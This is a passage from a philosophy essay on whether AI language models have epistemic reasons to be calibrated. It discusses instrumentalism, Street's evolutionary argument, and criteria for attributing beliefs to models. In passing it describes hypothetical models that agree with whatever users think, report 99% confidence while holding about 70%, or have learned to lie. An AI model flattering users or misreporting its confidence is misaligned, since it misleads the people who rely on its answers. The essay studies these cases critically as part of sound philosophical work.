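Calibration can serve one of these objectives without serving the others. It reduces a base model's training loss even if the developers only want an entertaining chatbot and the model has no goals. A hospital may need calibrated confidence from a diagnostic assistant whose training rewarded only correct answers. An agent trying to finish a building on budget would benefit from calibrated cost estimates, even if its training rewarded agreeable answers and its owner wanted optimistic figures to show investors.

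Boge worries more about scientists who don't notice that the training objective leaves out something they value than about those who give it up knowingly, as he thinks happened with AlphaFold2. A developer who rewards only correct answers and assumes that honest confidence will follow has missed an omission of this kind.

On most instrumentalist views, a believer's reasons come from its own goals, so a training objective or a user's purpose gives an AI system a reason only if the system shares that goal.

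### The argument from training

The tempting argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a system is calibrated varies with what its training rewards.
2. A categorical reason to be calibrated would move any capable thinker, however it was trained.
3. So the reason to be calibrated is not categorical.

The evidence for the first premise is good, since Damani and colleagues greatly improved a model's calibration by changing its reward.

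The second premise is much weaker, because thinkers can fail to respond to reasons they have. A clever swindler may not care at all about his victims' rights. Someone who thinks those rights give everyone a categorical reason not to steal won't change her mind when she meets him, but will say that he is ignoring a reason he has.

People ignore hypothetical reasons too. A smoker may want to be healthy, know that stopping would help, and still light another cigarette. If failing to respond to a reason showed that one didn't have it, he would have no reason to stop. The argument would therefore also rule out hypothetical reasons, which it was meant to allow.

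If "capable" means "good at responding to reasons", the premise that a categorical reason would move any capable system is nearly true by definition. But a miscalibrated system is then no longer a counterexample to categorical reasons, because it might not be capable in this sense. If "capable" means good at mathematics or programming, capable but miscalibrated systems clearly exist, but there is little ground for thinking that a categorical reason would have to move them.

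A more modest premise is easier to defend. According to *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), the philosophers Stoljar and Zhang hold that if something never responds correctly to its evidence, we should conclude that it isn't a thinker. But a system can respond correctly to a lot of evidence and still be overconfident, as people are.

Constitutivists about epistemic norms think that these norms follow from the nature of belief. Some appeal to the transparency that Shah described, and others to the oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it is". Greenberg and Cowie (2018), in *Constitutivism about epistemic normativity*, object that both arguments rely on implausible claims about how accepting a norm relates to being motivated by it. The argument from training needs an even stronger claim, that a reason would motivate thinkers who may never have accepted any norm.

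Worsnip mentions two weaker links between reasons and motivation that many philosophers accept. One is that a reason must be able to move the person who has it. The other is that it would move her if she reasoned perfectly. An overconfident system is compatible with both, since it might lower its confidence if a user showed it its track record, and nobody thinks it reasons perfectly.

Trained systems still matter to Worsnip's view, because part of his case is that people respond to evidence without needing a goal. Suppose developers reward one model for following evidence and another for agreeing with its users. A letter about Russell's smudged handwriting might convince the first model that he was left-handed, while the second would agree with whatever the user thought.

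This would suggest that only some histories produce a habit of responding to evidence. People have such a history too. Following evidence was useful to their ancestors, which may explain why people follow it today even when they have no goal in mind. Usefulness could then be part of the explanation, but that doesn't support instrumentalism, which requires the goal to be the believer's own. These goals belonged to the ancestors and, in the model's case, to the developers.

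### Calibration without a goal

The opposite argument starts from the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues studied, which were well calibrated when they answered immediately. Nobody had rewarded calibration as such, and there is no sign that the models aimed at it. If a system can be calibrated without having any goal that calibration serves, perhaps the reason to be calibrated doesn't depend on a goal either.

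This confuses doing what there is reason to do with doing it for that reason. Suppose someone never eats prawns because she dislikes the taste, and doesn't know that she is dangerously allergic to them. Her allergy gives her a reason to avoid prawns but has no influence on her diet, so we can't learn from her diet whether reasons to stay healthy are categorical. Similarly, if Nakkiran and colleagues are right, base models are calibrated because an easily learned adjustment reduces their loss, and that explanation involves neither hypothetical nor categorical reasons.

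Even a much stronger finding wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose that every highly capable system turned out to be calibrated, whatever its training rewarded. Anti-instrumentalism and Kornblith's view would both predict this. An anti-instrumentalist could say that capable thinkers recognise the reasons that evidence gives them, and Kornblith could say that accurate beliefs help with any goal, so capable agents come to have them.

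### A system that is 99% sure

Suppose a system answers 1,000 trivia questions, reports 99% confidence in every answer, and gets 700 right. Someone who trusts its figures expects 10 mistakes and gets 300. Its average Brier penalty is 0.294, which it could have reduced to 0.21 by reporting 70% each time. The system's only goal is to finish the list, and overconfidence doesn't slow it down.

The reported 99% might not be the system's credence. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose measuring a model's credence in a claim by asking the model whether the claim is true. They add up the probabilities that the model gives to all the ways of saying yes, and divide the total by the probability that it says either yes or no. If "yes" gets 63%, "no" gets 27%, and replies that avoid the question get 10%, the credence is 63/90, or 70%. A model with this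 credence that reports 99% has a calibrated credence but reports it misleadingly. They think this mismatch arguably violates a norm of coherence. They also warn that their measure won't work for a model that has learned to lie.

The dispute about epistemic reasons concerns the harder case, in which the system's credence really is 99%.

Instrumentalists would say the system has no reason to be less confident. A norm-instrumentalist would add that it isn't irrational either, because its credence doesn't frustrate any epistemic goal it has. Kornblith would ask whether the system uses the same habits of thought for anything else, but the example rules out any effect on its goal. Dyke could still find a reason in the aims of an epistemic community, if the system belongs to one.

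For Worsnip, the answer depends on the evidence for each credence. If the system has only weak evidence about who won an election in 1843, it has a reason not to be 99% sure of its answer, and that reason doesn't depend on getting to the end of the list. Its poor record gives it a further reason only if it has access to the record. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that standard models remember nothing from one conversation to the next. Such a system could make the same mistake thousands of times without being able to notice. Once a user pastes the record into the conversation, the system has a reason to be less sure of its next answer, whatever its goals.

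Papineau and Carter would agree that the credence is bad by epistemic standards, but deny that this alone gives the system any reason to change it. Papineau would look for something valuable that depends on the answers. If a doctor were relying on them, there would be a strong moral reason for somebody to correct the system's confidence, though perhaps not for the system itself. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper's coherence rule is more demanding. If the system's belief aims at truth, the rule requires the system to lower its confidence or stop having a view.

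All sides can agree that the user should read the system's 99% as 70% and that the developer should change the training. They disagree only about whether the system itself has a reason to change its credence. Observing how it responds to its record won't settle this, since an instrumentalist can accept that the evidence changes the system's credence while denying that the system had a reason to change it.

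### Street's argument from evolution

In *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009), Sharon Street also argues from the origins of belief to the nature of epistemic reasons, but more carefully than the argument from training does. She begins with the fact that every tiger anyone has met was carnivorous, which people take to be a reason to believe that the next one will be too. Street asks whether it is a reason because of our evaluative attitudes, such as what we value or count as a reason, or would be one regardless of them. Realists, in her sense, hold that some facts are reasons regardless of those attitudes.

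She gives realists a choice between accepting and rejecting an account of belief. On this account, a person believes a claim only if they treat considerations that bear on its truth as reasons for or against believing it.

Suppose they accept it. Street imagines Ben, who says that there is intelligent life on the moon. He knows that the moon has no water and that this makes life there unlikely, but he thinks that the only reasons for belief are considerations about what is amusing. On this account Ben doesn't believe what he says about the moon, because someone who thinks this way has no beliefs at all. Street concludes that nobody can be badly wrong about what counts as a reason for belief, since anyone who seems to be has stopped having beliefs. In her view, a truth that nobody could get badly wrong isn't independent of our attitudes.

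If realists reject the account, they have to explain why people's views about epistemic reasons happen to match the independent truth. Hofmann (2020), in *Is Evidence Normative?*, sets out the three explanations that Street considers:

- It is a coincidence, which she finds incredible.
- People have a special ability to detect truths about reasons, which she thinks is bad science.
- Creatures that treated evidence as a reason formed more true beliefs, and so survived and had more offspring.

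Street accepts the evolutionary explanation but thinks that realists can't use it. The explanation doesn't refer to independent truths about reasons, so it wouldn't explain why people's views match those truths.

Hofmann replies that realists can use this explanation of why people came to treat evidence as a reason, because it doesn't conflict with their view. Whether people are right to treat evidence that way is a separate question that needs its own argument. The reply is persuasive on this point, but realists who lack that argument are still left saying that what people treat as a reason matches what really is one only by luck.

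The seminar handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) finds a gap in the argument about Ben. Ben may have no genuine belief about the moon, but he could still weigh the philosophical arguments properly and come to believe, mistakenly, that evidence doesn't provide reasons. So someone can be wrong about reasons and still have beliefs. Evers (2015) likewise argues in *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* that neither option is very damaging for realists. Berker (2014) concludes more generally in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* that even if evolution profoundly affected people's normative judgements, this mostly shows nothing about what ultimately makes those judgements true.

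Street's own view faces a difficulty as well. The handout describes two ways she might explain epistemic reasons by attitudes. On the first, every agent must have beliefs, and so must treat evidence as a reason. On the second, practical reasons determine whether someone should form beliefs at all. The handout objects that needing some beliefs doesn't mean needing one about any particular question. The trivia system might need beliefs about how much of the list is left without needing any about who won an election in 1843.

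Street's challenge can be adapted to trained systems. Developers could have rewarded amusing answers instead of accurate ones, and a model trained that way might treat jokes as Ben does. So when a model trained for accuracy treats evidence as a reason, this doesn't independently support the view that evidence is one, because its developers already held that view and chose the reward accordingly. This removes one possible argument for categorical reasons but doesn't count against them.

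### Dependence on history without dependence on goals

Hofmann's positive view shows most clearly why we can't infer from training that reasons are hypothetical. He suggests that the norm of following evidence comes from the biological function of our belief-forming capacities, which is to produce true beliefs in response to evidence. On his view, they have this function because of how our ancestors evolved. If he is right, the norm depends on that history but applies to a person whatever she wants.

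Training might give a system a function in a similar way. The system would then have reasons that it wouldn't have had without that training but that still wouldn't depend on its goals. Dependence on training is therefore different from dependence on a goal, and the argument from training relies on equating them.

Papineau would object that a function isn't a reason. A similar objection applies to deriving epistemic reasons from the nature of belief, since standards of correctness never seem to be enough to create reasons. Horst defends the derivation against this objection in *In Defense of Constitutivism About Epistemic Normativity*. The disagreement is about functions and standards in general, so experiments on training can't resolve it.

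### Whether language models have beliefs

If a system has no beliefs, norms of belief can't apply to it. Economists can find out what a person believes by offering her bets or paying her according to her Brier score, but a language model can't receive the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for states that do the work of beliefs. They give four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

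- **Accuracy.** The states are mostly right on questions that the model should be able to answer. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest also testing calibration with claims that nobody could know, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.
- **Coherence.** They stay consistent when someone rewords, negates or combines the claims.
- **Uniformity.** The model represents truth in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
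- **Use.** The model relies on them in producing its answers. If researchers alter the state that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it registers as false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain.

Meeting one criterion isn't enough. One method of reading beliefs from a model's internal states was over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to 40–60%, so it had probably detected something other than belief. They leave open whether language models have any states that meet all four criteria. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that attributing beliefs to language models can help predict what they do, but concedes that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything.

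Hofweber and colleagues add a further condition. A toaster isn't irrational, because standards of rationality don't apply to it, whereas a person with contradictory beliefs fails to meet standards that do apply. They think that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that being false is enough to make it defective. The standard for a base model's states is instead how well they predict its training text. If a false but simple picture of the world predicted the text best, it would not be defective by that standard. They argue that later training that rewards truthfulness can make truth the standard, and that the model's states can then become beliefs. They acknowledge the worry that human raters really reward whatever the raters believe to be true.

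This has the strange consequence that base models, which were the best calibrated in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, would have no beliefs and so couldn't comply with any norm of belief. The norm might apply only after further training, which often makes calibration worse.

Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution also raises a doubt about Hofweber and colleagues' argument. They warn against inferring how a system works from what its training optimised, since evolution favoured reproduction and people still track the truth. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this, because their claim is about standards and not about how models work. But evolution sometimes favours useful errors too. If truth is still the standard for human beliefs, it is unclear why a base model should lack beliefs because a false picture could be useful.

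### Governed by a norm or measured against it

Having beliefs may not be enough, because something can meet a standard without being able to follow it. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, compares a courtroom recording with a witness. Both may convey that the defendant was at the scene, and we can check the recording for accuracy, but only the witness is obliged to tell the truth. Sarma argues that language models trained on human preferences are like the recording. Training combines accuracy, politeness and everything else into a single score, so the model can trade any of them for the others. On this view, a norm-governed agent must treat some violations as forbidden and be able to stop when it is about to commit one.

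The argument infers too much about how a finished model works from how developers train it. Training needs a single score, but it doesn't follow that the trained network weighs everything on one scale when it answers. The requirement also fits calibration poorly, because a forecaster who realises that she is too confident doesn't have to stop forecasting. She can lower her figure by a little or a lot.

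*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It holds that taking part in norms requires experience, intentionality and accountability. If Alice runs a model and passes on its claim, any responsibility for the claim is hers.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe language models as increasingly functioning as epistemic agents, meaning systems that pursue goals such as acquiring knowledge without constant human input and that affect what people know. If a system really has such goals, even an instrumentalist can say it has reasons to be calibrated. But Marchal and colleagues define agency by what systems do, and acknowledge a dispute over whether AI systems have justified beliefs. Their main argument for calibration is that people will depend on these systems, which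 gives developers a reason to build them well.

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, wants developers to give AI systems explicit epistemic norms that people can inspect and challenge. He uses words such as "belief" to interpret what the systems do, without claiming that they have minds. One of his observations suggests that a model's ability to state a norm is poor evidence that the norm governs it. He had a model rate the same political arguments under the names of different sources. At the end of one conversation, the model wrote that only the reasoning and evidence should count, but at the end of another, in which its ratings had varied by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, it emphasized the importance of considering the source. Both principles can be sound, but the model didn't explain when each applies.

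If the sceptics are right, calibration is only a design standard for these systems. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high is faulty, but it has no reason to read lower. The reasons belong to the people who make and use it, and some of those reasons may not be hypothetical. A company that builds a flood-warning system has a reason to calibrate its probabilities even if doing so attracts no customers, because people could drown. But that reason is moral, so it doesn't show that anyone has a categorical epistemic reason to be calibrated.
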